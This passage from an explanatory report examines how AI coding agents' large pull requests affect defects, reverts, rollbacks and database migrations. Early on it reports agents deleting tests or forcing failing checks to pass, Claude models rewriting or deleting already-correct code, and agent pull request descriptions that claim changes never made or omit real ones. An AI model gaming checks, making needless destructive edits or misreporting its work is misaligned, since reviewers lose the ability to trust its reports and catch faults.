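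GitHub's guide warns that some agents respond to a failing check by deleting the test or adding a command that makes a failure count as a success. A deleted ten-line test is 0.5% of the changed lines in a 2,000-line diff. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to look at changes to tests and automated checks before reading application code.

It isn't clear how often agents weaken tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared how agents and developers edited tests, but couldn't determine which group weakened them more because it didn't distinguish deleting a check from moving it to another function.

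Agents sometimes damage working code while trying to fix it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three Claude models by asking them to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. The models changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and in five of those runs Claude Fable 5.1 deleted the entire feature. When the models also had results from an automated checker that had found nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time.

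An inaccurate pull request description could keep a reviewer from noticing a missing service. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used an automated score to compare descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests and found that 1.7% matched poorly. The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the code, and 22.0% left out significant changes. In refactoring, omissions were the most common problem, at 40.5%.

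The true share of poor descriptions may be higher than 1.7%, because the score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. But Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions matched their code at least as well as people's did.

### Apiiro's security findings

Apiiro argues that AI has replaced small mistakes with more dangerous ones. It reports that syntax errors fell by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%, while architectural design flaws rose by 153% and privilege escalation paths by 322%. A privilege escalation path lets users gain powers they shouldn't have, as when the shop's customers could issue refunds.

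The text of the report doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, so they are hard to interpret. A 322% increase could mean a rise from 50 paths to 211 or from 5,000 to 21,100. IT Brew describes the figures as a comparison with code written without AI, but Apiiro doesn't explain how it separated the two kinds of code.

Apiiro also reports that AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024. This total would also have risen tenfold if developers had used AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality. Apiiro says larger pull requests compound the risk, but it doesn't give separate rates of findings for large and small ones.

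A scanner's finding may also be harmless, because it may be a flaw that no attacker can reach or a false alarm. For example, while developing the detector for one class of flaw, Kraishan discovered that it was flagging ordinary import statements as security problems, which had inflated the count about 150-fold.

After correcting this, Kraishan found at least one suspicious security pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. This is evidence against the idea that AI-written code is worse in every respect, but it doesn't refute Apiiro's claim about design flaws. Kraishan's method searches added lines for suspicious text, so it can't detect a missing permission check. Apiiro says scanners miss design flaws, although its own counts come from automated analysis. The increase in design flaws is plausible, but its size is uncertain without a published method and a hand-checked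 sample.

### The arithmetic of blast radius

Suppose a merge changes 20 services, and each change has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault. The chance that all 20 are free of faults is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one fault is about 33%. The expected number of faults is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

Splitting the merge doesn't reduce that number, because twenty separate merges, each with a 2% chance of a fault, also contain 0.4 faults on average. But splitting does change what happens when something breaks, as the table shows for a team that reverts the whole of any faulty merge.

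| How the team merges the 20 changes | Chance that any one merge is faulty | Changes to investigate if it is | Sound changes lost to reverts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 33% | 20 | 6.2 |
| Four merges of five | 10% | 5 | 1.5 |
| One at a time | 2% | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the 20 changes multiplied by the chance that each one's merge is faulty, minus the 0.4 changes expected to be faulty themselves. For the single merge, that is 20 × 0.332 − 0.4, or about 6.2. A large merge also has about a 6% chance of containing two or more faults, whose symptoms engineers may struggle to tell apart.

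These benefits depend on separate releases as well as separate pull requests. If the team merges 20 small pull requests in the morning and deploys them all at noon, every fault reaches users at once and the engineers again have 20 changes to investigate. If the team instead deploys them one at a time and watches each for an hour, it can stop at the first sign of trouble, before releasing the rest.

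Splitting can also create faults when the changes depend on each other. If the shop updates 20 services in sequence, it passes through 19 stages in which some services use the old header and some use the new one. Unless the services can handle both, refunds or payments may fail during the update even though every final version is correct.

The 33% figure would also change if the faults weren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the same mistake in every service. In the extreme case, all 20 changes are faulty or none are. The chance of any fault then falls to 2%, but a fault affects every service. The expected number of faulty changes is still 0.4.

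Wang and colleagues' results suggest that real faults are slightly more likely to occur together in the same task than they would be by chance. On tasks with two repositories, the best agent got 63% of the repositories right. It would have completed about 40% of those tasks if its successes had been independent, and it actually completed 43%. On tasks with three repositories, independent successes would have given a completion rate of about 30%, and the actual rate was 38%, though there were only 13 such tasks.

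Counting services doesn't fully measure blast radius either, because some services matter far more than others. A fault in the shop's gateway could stop every sale, while one in its gift-wrapping service would inconvenience a few customers. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that one faulty fix to Microsoft 365's gateway servers led to a major outage in November 2026. Microsoft said AI agents weren't involved.

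### Size and spread as predictors of defects

Researchers linked defects to widely spread changes long before coding agents existed. In 2000, Mockus and Weiss studied changes to the software of the 5ESS telephone switch and found that the number of subsystems a change touched was related to its chance of causing a defect.

Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested the idea on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. For most projects, they traced each bug fix back to the change that introduced the faulty lines. They then built a model from 14 features of each change, including its size, the number of files it touched and the author's experience. Changes that touched more files, or added more lines relative to the size of the existing files, were more likely to introduce bugs.

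The model identified 64% of the changes that caused defects, but only 34% of the changes it flagged did so. Defective changes that touched few files were among those it was most likely to miss. According to Zeller's debugging lecture *Learning from Mistakes*, even among one-line changes, 4% introduce new errors.

When Kamei and colleagues accounted for the effort of reviewing each change, the result for commercial projects reversed, and changes spread across more files had a lower risk per line reviewed. For example, a 1,000-line change with a 40% chance of a defect is four times as likely to be defective as a 50-line change with a 10% chance. But a reviewer who read 1,000 lines of the small changes would cover 20 of them, and about two would be defective.

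Part of this reversal may arise because the researchers counted a change with five defects the same as a change with one. In the example of 20 services, a single merge has a 33% chance of counting as defective, while 20 separate merges produce an average of 0.4 defective merges. The single merge would therefore look about 17% safer for the same amount of code, even though it contained as many defects.

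A recent study at Amazon suggests that the structure of code predicts incidents better than the amount of change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compared 149 Prime Video commits linked to incidents with 2,831 others. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most risky changes and raises few false alarms. A model that used only the structure of the code, such as the number of branches and nested conditions, scored 0.809, compared with 0.565 for one that used only the amount of change, such as lines added and files touched. Adding the amount of change to the other features made no real difference.

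Kurup and colleagues averaged their measurements across the files in each commit, so ten changed lines in each of 40 files would have the same average line count as ten changed lines in one file. The study therefore doesn't show that total size is irrelevant. The history of the code may matter too. Graves, Karr and colleagues found that the length of a module (a section of a program) didn't help predict its future faults once they accounted for how often developers had changed it.

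Size is a particularly poor guide to the risk of a mechanical change. Renaming a function might alter 400 lines in 40 files, but every edit is the same, and in many programming languages the program won't build if the developer misses one. A four-line change to the rule for issuing refunds could be much riskier.

But mechanical changes can still be dangerous, as Ferdous and colleagues' figures for agents' refactoring and chores suggest. The shop's header change was a simple rename. The refunds service still built without errors because build tools treat a header's name as ordinary text.

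## Why is a large merge hard to undo, and what makes it easier?

Engineers may have to undo a harmful merge in both the repository, which holds the code, and the running system, which also holds customers' data. A large merge is harder to undo in the repository because more work could be lost and the fault could be in more places. In the running system, a one-line change can be as hard to reverse as a long one if it alters stored data or the messages between services.

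### What a revert removes

Most teams record changes to their code with a program called Git. Its revert command adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one, deleting the lines that commit added and restoring the lines it deleted. The earlier commit stays in the history. On GitHub, reverting a pull request opens a second pull request, which someone has to merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*.

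The steps for undoing a pull request depend on how the team merged it. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three methods. A squash merge combines all the branch's commits into one, so Git has only one commit to reverse. A merge commit keeps the separate commits and adds another that joins them to the main branch. This new commit has two parents, and according to Git's manual, the developer must specify which one is the main line before Git can reverse it. A rebase adds the branch's commits to the main branch one by one, and a developer can also reverse them one by one.

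Reverting a squash merge or a merge commit undoes every change in the pull request. If ten lines of a 2,000-line pull request are faulty, the revert also undoes the other 1,990, including any urgent fixes.

### Conflicts with later work

Git can reverse a commit automatically only if the lines that commit changed are still as it left them. Suppose a pull request adds a line that capitalises discount codes, and a colleague later edits that line to strip stray spaces too. If someone reverts the pull request, Git reports a conflict, and a person has to decide whether to delete the whole line or keep the part that strips spaces. Atlassian's *How Revert Pull Request works*, a guide to the company's code-hosting software, warns that developers may have to resolve such conflicts on their own machines.

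A large pull request touches more files, so colleagues are likely to edit one of them sooner after the merge. Suppose colleagues have a 2% chance of editing any given file on a working day, independently of other files and days. After three working days, the chance that they have edited at least one file in a two-file pull request is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. For a 40-file pull request, it is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or 91%. Many of those edits will be in other parts of the file and cause no conflict, so the chance of a conflict when reverting is lower than these figures.

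A revert can also break the program without causing a conflict. If a colleague has since written code that calls a function the pull request added, the revert will delete that function and the next build will fail.

### Merging a reverted branch again

Suppose a branch adds gift cards to the online shop in two commits. The team merges it with a merge commit, finds a bug and reverts the merge. The developer adds a third commit that fixes the bug and merges the branch again. The shared code now contains the fix but no gift cards.

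*How to revert a faulty merge* (2008), by Git's creator, Linus Torvalds, and its maintainer, Junio Hamano, explains that reverting a merge changes the files back but leaves the merged commits in the main branch's history. Suppose a branch with two commits is merged, the merge is reverted, and the branch then gains a third commit. Merging the branch again brings in only the third commit, because Git treats the first two as already merged.

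The solution is to revert the revert, which puts the gift cards back, and then merge the corrected branch. But this is the wrong procedure if the developer has rebuilt the branch from scratch with new commits. Git merges those normally as new work, and reverting the revert would bring back the faulty version, which would conflict with them. Yorav-Raphael (2024), in *Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt*, complained to Git's mailing list that people have to remember to revert the revert before the next merge, possibly weeks later.

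Squash merges usually avoid the problem, because they leave no record that the branch itself was merged into the main one. But they also leave the separate commits out of the main branch, and engineers may need those to find the fault.

### Finding the faulty part

Torvalds and Hamano advise against reverting a whole merge if there is an alternative. They recommend searching the branch for the commit that caused the problem and fixing or reverting only that commit.

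Git's bisect command uses binary search to find the commit that introduced a fault. Suppose a branch added 20 commits of 100 lines each, and a test that passed before the merge now fails. The engineer runs the test on the code as it stood after the tenth commit. If it fails, one of the first ten commits introduced the fault, and if it passes, one of the last ten did. Each further test roughly halves the number of remaining commits, from 10 to 5, then to at most 3, 2 and 1. The engineer finds the faulty commit in at most five tests and then has 100 lines to read. In general, searching n commits takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up.

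If the same code arrived as one commit of 2,000 lines, bisect could only identify that commit, leaving all 2,000 lines to search for the bug. At the speed recommended in the Cisco study, reading them would take four to five hours, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for 100 lines. The five tests would have to take about 45 minutes each before running them and reading 100 lines took as long as reading all 2,000.

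Bisect needs a test that reliably reproduces the fault, and the program has to build at each commit the engineer tries. A branch may not meet these conditions, though Git lets the engineer skip a commit that can't be tested. Git can also run the whole search automatically if the test is a command. If two commits cause a fault only in combination, the search finds the later one, which may look correct on its own.

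Small commits within a large pull request make changes as easy to undo as small pull requests do, provided the team keeps the commits. A squash merge combines them into one commit on the main branch, though the original commits may survive on the pull request's branch if nobody has deleted it.

Reverting a merge also makes it harder to search the history later for the commit that caused a bug. Reverting a merge of 20 commits creates a single commit that changes 2,000 lines, and reverting that revert creates another. If a search ends at either one, the engineer again has to read all 2,000 lines.

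Companies can automate the search for a faulty change. According to Google Cloud's account of how it manages change, Google's system can often identify the change responsible and roll it back when a test fails after changes have merged. The system removes the whole proposed change, so rolling back a large one also removes its sound parts.

### Three services and a renamed column

Undoing the code may do nothing for customers, or even make matters worse. Suppose the online shop stores the total of each order in pounds, in a database column called "total". A developer asks an agent to store it in pence instead, and the agent opens one pull request with four parts:

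- A migration, which is a script that alters the database, renames the column "total_pence" and multiplies every value by 100.
- The checkout service writes each new order's total to the renamed column.
- The refunds service reads that column and sends the payments service a request with a field called "amount_pence", where it used to send "amount" in pounds.
- The payments service reads the new field.

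The team runs the migration at 10:00 and installs the new services over the next few minutes. At 11:00 someone notices that the new checkout ignores discount codes. The shop has taken 600 orders in that hour.

An engineer reverts the pull request and reinstalls the old checkout service to fix a fault that overcharged some customers. The revert changes only the files in the repository, so the database column is still called "total_pence". The old service tries to write to "total", which no longer exists, and now every order fails.

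The engineers therefore have to reverse the migration as well. If they restore the column's name but forget to divide the values by 100, a customer who returns a £25 purchase will receive £2,500. Restoring the old column also breaks the new refunds service, so they have to roll back that service and then payments, although neither had a fault.

Even then, the database has 600 orders that weren't there at 10:00. Some have the wrong total, and someone has to find those customers and repay them. Engineers of Amazon's DynamoDB database service found that a rolled-back system might not match its original state, and that tests often leave out the rollback procedure (paper quoted in Willison, 2022).

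Engineers can convert the pence back into pounds, but a migration that deletes a column loses the values in it. *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a manual that the code-hosting company GitLab wrote for its own developers, includes a sample script for deleting a column. The script's reverse step adds the column back empty. The shop could restore a backup from 10:00, but that would erase the 600 orders unless engineers copied them back in.

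### Old and new versions side by side

The shop's plan would have failed even if the checkout code had been bug-free. Once the migration renames the column, the old checkout service fails until the team replaces it. If the team installs the new service before the migration, the new service fails until the migration runs. The only way to avoid both failures is to close the shop for the update.

The old and new versions of a program can overlap for a long time during a deployment, because a busy service runs on many servers and companies replace them in groups to keep it available. A typical gradual deployment replaces no more than a third of the servers at once, according to *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Until the last group is replaced, both versions read and write the same data.

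Even a small change can cause trouble during deployment or rollback. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes servers that signal each other every five seconds to show that they are working. A developer changes one number, raising the interval to ten seconds. During deployment, the old servers receive no signal from the new ones for more than five seconds, treat them as failed and cut the connection. A rollback has the same problem because it also runs both versions at once for a time.

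*Ensuring rollback safety* reports that changes to how programs write data or exchange messages are the most common reason Amazon can't roll back. For example, if a new version starts compressing the data it saves, the old version can't read anything saved since the deployment.

The best evidence on these failures comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. They examined 123 failures that happened during upgrades, taken from the bug records of eight open-source systems that run across many machines, such as the Cassandra database and the Kafka messaging system. They excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version.

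An incompatibility between the old version and the new one caused 63% of the cases. Of these incompatibilities, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages. Two-thirds of the 123 failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of all kinds. Before release, developers caught only 42 of the 112 failures with known dates.

In one Cassandra failure, administrators could neither complete the upgrade nor roll it back. The new version crashed on startup because it couldn't handle an old storage format. Before crashing, it wrote log files that the old version couldn't read, so the old version would also have crashed if reinstalled.

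These numbers cover only upgrades that failed, so they don't show how often upgrades fail. An earlier random sample of 198 failures in such systems contained only seven from upgrades. Users may also be less likely to report a failure that they can escape by going back to the old version, which would make the sample look worse than typical upgrades. Databases also store far more data in their own formats than an online shop does, but the problem isn't confined to databases. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 112 severe incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which 21% involved incompatible assumptions about data formats, some of them caused by upgrades. Neither study looked at whether large changes were more likely than small ones to cause these failures.

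### Changing the database in steps

The shop can avoid most of this by keeping the old column until nothing needs it. This technique is called expand/contract, and Hodgson (2023) describes four stages in *Expand/Contract*. The team expands the database to hold both the old and new forms, fills in the new form for existing records, moves every reader to it, and contracts the database by removing the old form. Each stage works with the one before, so the team can go back a stage without breaking anything.

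AWS uses a similar technique, called two-phase deployment, for messages between servers. The Prepare phase updates every server to read the new format while still writing the old one. In the Activate phase, the servers start writing the new format. If Activate goes wrong, the team returns to the prepared version, which can read both formats.

The table shows the shop's change rebuilt with these techniques. Each row is a separate release.

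| Step | Change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty "total_pence" column beside "total" | Delete it, since nothing uses it |
| 2 | Payments accepts requests in pounds or pence | Reinstall the old payments service |
| 3 | Checkout writes both columns | Reinstall the old checkout service |
| 4 | A script fills in "total_pence" for earlier orders | Correct the script and run it again |
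| 5 | Refunds reads "total_pence" and sends "amount_pence" | Reinstall the old refunds service |
| 6 | Checkout stops writing "total" | Reinstall the previous checkout service and fill in the missing totals |
| 7 | Delete "total", and stop accepting requests in pounds | Recalculate every total from "total_pence" |

In this version, the checkout fault reaches customers in step 3. The old column is still there and the other two services don't use the new one yet, so the engineers reinstall only one service and sales continue. They still have to repay the customers who lost their discounts.

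The order of the steps matters in both deployment and rollback. Payments has to accept pence before refunds sends any, so the team deploys payments, the reader, first. During a rollback, refunds must return to pounds before the team reinstalls the old payments service, or payments will receive requests it can't read. AWS states the general rule that readers should be deployed before writers, and writers rolled back before readers. An engineer who reverts one large pull request and redeploys everything at once can't control that order.

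A team also can't roll back to every earlier version. Once refunds are sent in pence, the version of payments from before step 2 is unusable. AWS therefore waits between Prepare and Activate, usually for a few days, until it is confident it won't need the earlier version. It also checks that every server has the prepared version, because many deployment tools report success when only a minimum number do.

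Sometimes a team can keep an interface compatible more simply. The refunds service could send both "amount" and "amount_pence" for a while. The old payments service would read "amount", the new one would read "amount_pence", and each would ignore the other field, so the team could install or roll back payments at any time. AWS notes that it can skip two-phase deployment if old versions ignore fields they don't recognize and keep them when they save a record. But the new field has to be optional. In two of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe, developers added a required field, and the new version crashed or raised errors because data from the old version lacked it.

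### What the extra steps cost

The shop now has seven releases instead of one. Hodgson estimates that a practised team that can deploy at any time can complete a four-stage change in an hour or two, while a team that deploys every two weeks needs a month or two. The first team would take much longer if it waited a few days for problems to appear.

A large database adds more time. GitLab can rename a column in a small table within one release, with a tool that copies the data and keeps the two columns in sync. For large tables, it copies the data in the background over several releases, because copying it all at once would delay deployment and strain the database.

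Deleting a database column at GitLab takes three releases, even when no code uses the column. Developers add an instruction to ignore the column in the first release, delete the column in the second, and remove the instruction in the third. The first step is needed because GitLab's software stores the list of columns when it starts and may look for a column that has since been deleted. GitLab expanded its explanation of this step after an incident in its live system, according to its *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*.

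These benefits disappear if the steps reach customers together. GitLab spreads the steps over separate releases partly so that no deployment can combine them, since customers who run their own copy may install a whole month's changes at once.

Teams also tend to leave the job unfinished. The shop gets what it wanted at step 5, and the remaining two steps are easy to postpone because they bring no visible benefit. Hodgson has seen several teams stall at this point. Until they finish, they must maintain two columns that can disagree, and a new developer (or agent) may read the wrong one. Expand/contract also takes several coordinated deployments and sustained attention, so Hodgson advises teams that can take their system offline to consider changing everything at once. A small shop with no customers at 4 a.m. may be better off taking its system down for ten minutes then.

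Teams have used expand/contract less for interfaces between services than for databases. *API expand-contract* (2021), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reported low adoption for service interfaces, with teams using complicated version numbers or simply breaking the old interface. That assessment is five years old and gives no figures.

### Checking that versions can work together

A contract test checks the messages that one service sends against what another service needs, without running the two together. For example, the payments team might record that it needs a field called "amount", in pounds, from the refunds service. If a developer removes that field, the test fails before the change can merge.

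This kind of test can miss problems in large pull requests. The shop's original pull request changed both sides of the agreement, so a test comparing new refunds with new payments would have passed. To catch the problem, the test needed to compare each new service with the version of the other that was already live. A test meant to protect rollback likewise has to compare each new service with the version of the other that the team might go back to.

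Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such comparisons are useful. Their tool, which compares the declared data formats in different versions of a program, found 878 unreported incompatibilities in seven systems. Of these, 700 would cause a failure whenever the relevant code ran. Similar tools already existed, so the developers evidently hadn't been using them or had ignored the results.

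Of the 77 incompatibilities in the collection of past failures, only nine involved the kinds of declared format the tool can read. Another 41 involved formats that developers had invented for their own system. The remaining 27 concerned meaning, such as when both versions read a value correctly but treat it differently. If the shop had switched from pounds to pence without renaming the field, comparing formats would not have revealed the problem.

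Running the old and new versions together catches more faults. Before a release, AWS installs the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on the rest, and then rolls them all back, with realistic traffic throughout. Its engineers learned to make the test environment closely match the live system. In one case, a faulty change passed because each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time.

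Such tests can be simple. None of the 123 failures required more than three machines to reproduce, and close to 90% didn't depend on precise timing. Zhang and colleagues' automated tester found 20 new upgrade failures in four systems. However, it reproduced only five of 15 known ones, mostly because the systems' existing tests didn't exercise the right features.

Teams can also practise rollbacks on the live system. Writing as a Google reliability engineer, Hilton (2017) recommends in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that a team roll back deliberately if it hasn't done so for a few weeks. It is better to discover that the rollback procedure is broken while the new version is working well.

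### Feature flags and gradual release

A feature flag could make step 5 faster to undo. The refunds service would contain both the old code and the new, and an engineer could switch between them in seconds without reinstalling anything. This works only while the data the old code uses is still available. If checkout has already stopped writing "total", the old refunds code would read a column with missing values.

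Reusing an old flag can make a rollback dangerous. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma quotes an account by the SEC, the US securities regulator, of how the trading firm Knight Capital did this in 2012. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, and Knight reused it in the code that replaced Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where the flag still started the old function. According to the SEC, the system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In a situation like this, reinstalling the old version on the other seven servers spreads the fault, because the flag then starts the old function on those servers too.

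Gradual release limits how many customers a fault reaches. As Brooker (2022) points out, gradual release doesn't make a fault less likely, and it helps only if the team waits long enough between stages to notice trouble. Suppose the shop takes 600 orders an hour and sends 5% of them to the new checkout. If the new checkout gets every order wrong, an hour's delay in noticing affects 30 orders instead of 600.

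Rare faults take longer to appear. If the new checkout fails on one order in 200, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%, in 600 orders, but 14% in 30 orders. With 5% of the traffic, the shop would need about 20 hours to reach the same 95% chance. Google Cloud's rollouts typically take a week, beginning with a few copies of a service and expanding in waves. No new wave starts at night or on a weekend. If each of the shop's seven steps took a week, the switch to pence would take nearly two months.

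Software can trigger a rollback automatically. At Google Cloud, an automated system compares servers with and without the change. If any health measure is worse on the changed servers, it alerts the service's owners and pauses or reverses the rollout. This saves the time an engineer would take to notice the problem and find the right command. But automatic rollback is only as safe as the rollback itself. Under the shop's original plan, it would have reinstalled the old checkout service within minutes and stopped all sales before anyone had looked at the fault.

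### Rolling forward

Google advises rolling back first and investigating afterwards when a rollback is safe. Hilton gives two reasons for not rushing out a fix instead. Developers under pressure make mistakes, and Google has often seen a rushed fix fail or make things worse. Even a fix that works moves the system further from the last version known to be good, and may expose other bugs that the original bug had hidden. Google Cloud tells its engineers to roll back a recent change if they can't rule it out as the cause of an incident.

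Rolling forward is better when the old version is no longer safe. The old version is unsafe if it can't read data the new version has written, as at 11:00 in the shop's original plan, or if restoring it would reopen a security hole. Rolling forward is also necessary for mobile apps, because a company can reinstall an old version on its own servers but not on its customers' phones. If data is already damaged, neither version will repair it, so engineers have to write a correction either way.

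For less urgent problems, the choice between rolling back and waiting for a fix depends on how much good work a rollback would remove. AWS advises teams that have rolled back one environment, such as one region's servers, to consider rolling back the others too, or to leave them until a corrected release is ready if the fault seems local. A large merge strengthens the case for waiting because a rollback removes more features that more colleagues depend on. This is a better reason to make releases smaller than to rush fixes.

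Google's 2017 advice to roll back probably still holds when coding agents can write a fix in minutes, because the fix must also be reviewed, tested and deployed. Nobody appears to have compared rollbacks with agent-written fixes, but simple arithmetic suggests how much time an agent would save. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to write a fix, and review, automated tests and deployment take 20 minutes each, so an attempt takes two hours. If each attempt has a 75% chance of working, the average time to a working fix is 120 ÷ 0.75, or 160 minutes. An agent that writes the fix in 5 minutes reduces this to about 87 minutes, while a rollback needs only the 20-minute deployment.

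In this example, even if an agent wrote the fix instantly, the rest of the process would still take an average of 80 minutes. A team could save time by skipping review or tests, but those protect it from the rushed mistakes that Hilton describes. An agent doesn't feel the pressure of an outage, but it can still misdiagnose the fault, as the Claude models in *Fixed or Deleted?* did when they changed code that was already correct.

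Agents help more when a team can't roll back, because every minute saved in writing the fix shortens the outage. They could also make rollbacks less disruptive. If an agent can find the fault in a 2,000-line change and prepare a corrected version the same afternoon, the team loses the working parts of the change for hours instead of days, and can test the correction while customers use the old version.

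## Are AI-written changes reverted more often, or the cause of more incidents?

Most studies that count reverts find no increase with AI. The evidence on later bug fixes is mixed, with some studies finding that agents' code needs more of them. Surveys link AI use to less stable releases. Hardly any of this research separates the effect of AI authorship from the effect of pull request size.

### Reverts

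The best company data comes from He and colleagues, who studied a company where pull requests per developer doubled while the share that were reverts fell slightly. They estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4, which would cut the share of reverts by about a fifth. The company still had more reverts to deal with, which means more interruptions even if each pull request is safer.

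These figures count pull requests that are reverts, not pull requests that someone later reverted. After the mandate, pull requests with the company's AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This shows only that few reverts carried the label, not that developers undo AI-written changes less often.

In open-source projects, revert rates vary by agent. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. They reverted commits from the agent Aider 82% less often than people's, and commits from the agent OpenHands 34% more often.

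OpenHands may also make larger changes. In a sample from the same projects, 34% of its 41 commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of 58 human commits. With so few commits, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the sample can't show that size caused the extra reverts.

### Why revert rates can mislead

Engineers often repair a large change instead of reverting it, because other work depends on it or the old code can't read the new data. Large changes can therefore have a low revert rate even when many of them are faulty. Suppose a team merges 1,000 small pull requests, of which 20 are faulty, and 1,000 large ones, of which 60 are faulty. If engineers revert 80% of the faulty small ones but only 20% of the faulty large ones, they will revert 16 small pull requests and 12 large ones. The large pull requests will have the lower revert rate even though they are three times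 as likely to be faulty.

Teams also tend to give AI the safer work. Suppose 1% of routine changes and 5% of complex ones are reverted, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI's changes are routine but only 40% of people's are, AI's revert rate is 1.8% and people's is 3.4%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the changes labelled as AI-written at their company may be safer than the rest. Meta's RADAR has the same problem, since it lands only diffs that it rates as low-risk and should therefore have a low revert rate.

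### Later bug fixes

Counting bug fixes captures some of the faults that developers repair without a revert. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from popular projects in the AIDev dataset for 30 days. They searched for later fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then used an AI model to judge whether each fix repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. In a sample they checked by hand, 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine.

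The agents' pull requests needed such a fix 3.68% of the time, compared with 2.34% for people's pull requests over the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These results are based on only 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones that needed fixing, all merged before July 2025, so they apply to agents that are now several generations old.

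Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't match the pull requests by size, but size probably doesn't explain the gap. Ogenrwot and Businge found that people's merged pull requests in AIDev tend to be larger than agents', so comparing pull requests of equal size might make agents look worse.

He and colleagues found no comparable gap at their company. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that people who had just used AI were busier in general. The comparison accounted for pull request size, but it is a crude test of quality because it counted any fix by the same author in the repository, even for an unrelated bug, and missed fixes by colleagues. Fixes counted this way followed nearly half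 of all pull requests.

### How long the code survives

Researchers can also measure how soon someone changes or deletes new code. GitClear, which sells code analytics, found that developers were reverting or rewriting more of their code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. If agents' code is disposable in this way, its lines should survive for less time than lines written by people.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that later commits did not change AI agents' lines more often than people's. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. When every pull request counted equally, agents' lines were changed at a 17% lower rate than people's in the same repository. The difference was not statistically significant when every line counted equally.

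Counting each pull request equally can give a different result from counting each line equally, because a few huge pull requests contain many of the lines. A single pull request supplied 41.6% of the lines from Devin. The share of Devin's lines that developers later changed was 38% when each pull request counted equally but 24% when each line did, because developers changed a smaller share of the lines in its large pull requests than in its small ones. This is some evidence against the idea that large AI-written changes need constant repair, although code can also go unchanged because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it.

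*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from about 110,000 pull requests. People's commits were more likely than those of any of the five agents to have every line still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks, though the differences were small.

Large commits are less likely to pass this test. The median pull request in the study was 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. If each line has an independent 0.1% chance of being changed, a 60-line commit has a 94% chance of surviving intact and a 376-line commit has a 69% chance. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's pull requests were no larger than people's. Codex's pull requests were also more often in repositories with no stars (about 75%, compared with 40.5% of people's), and code in a new personal project may change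 quickly whoever wrote it.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined why lines written by agents and people were later changed in 182 open-source projects. The overall rate of change was similar, but bug fixes were 49% more frequent for agents' lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The estimated rate of reverts was 42% higher for agents' lines, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to 254% higher, which is too wide to show whether agents' lines are reverted more often.

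Review may affect how often agents' code is changed. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-percentage-point increase in a project's no-review rate, the rate at which lines written by agents were changed rose by about 6% relative to the rate for lines written by people. But the no-review rate and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much such results depend on method by analysing their data in 88 ways and rerunning the designs of five other studies. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than code written by people under nearly every method. Developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories, but in only three once the researchers stopped treating lines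 from the same project as independent. One reformatting commit can change thousands of lines, so counting each line as separate evidence makes a result look far more certain than it is.

Xia and Miller also found no significant difference in overall survival. The higher rate of bug fixes they found depended on how they identified a fix. Simple keyword rules often disagreed with human labels, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched one researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. The higher bug-fix rate is plausible but needs confirmation with other classifiers.

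### DORA's surveys

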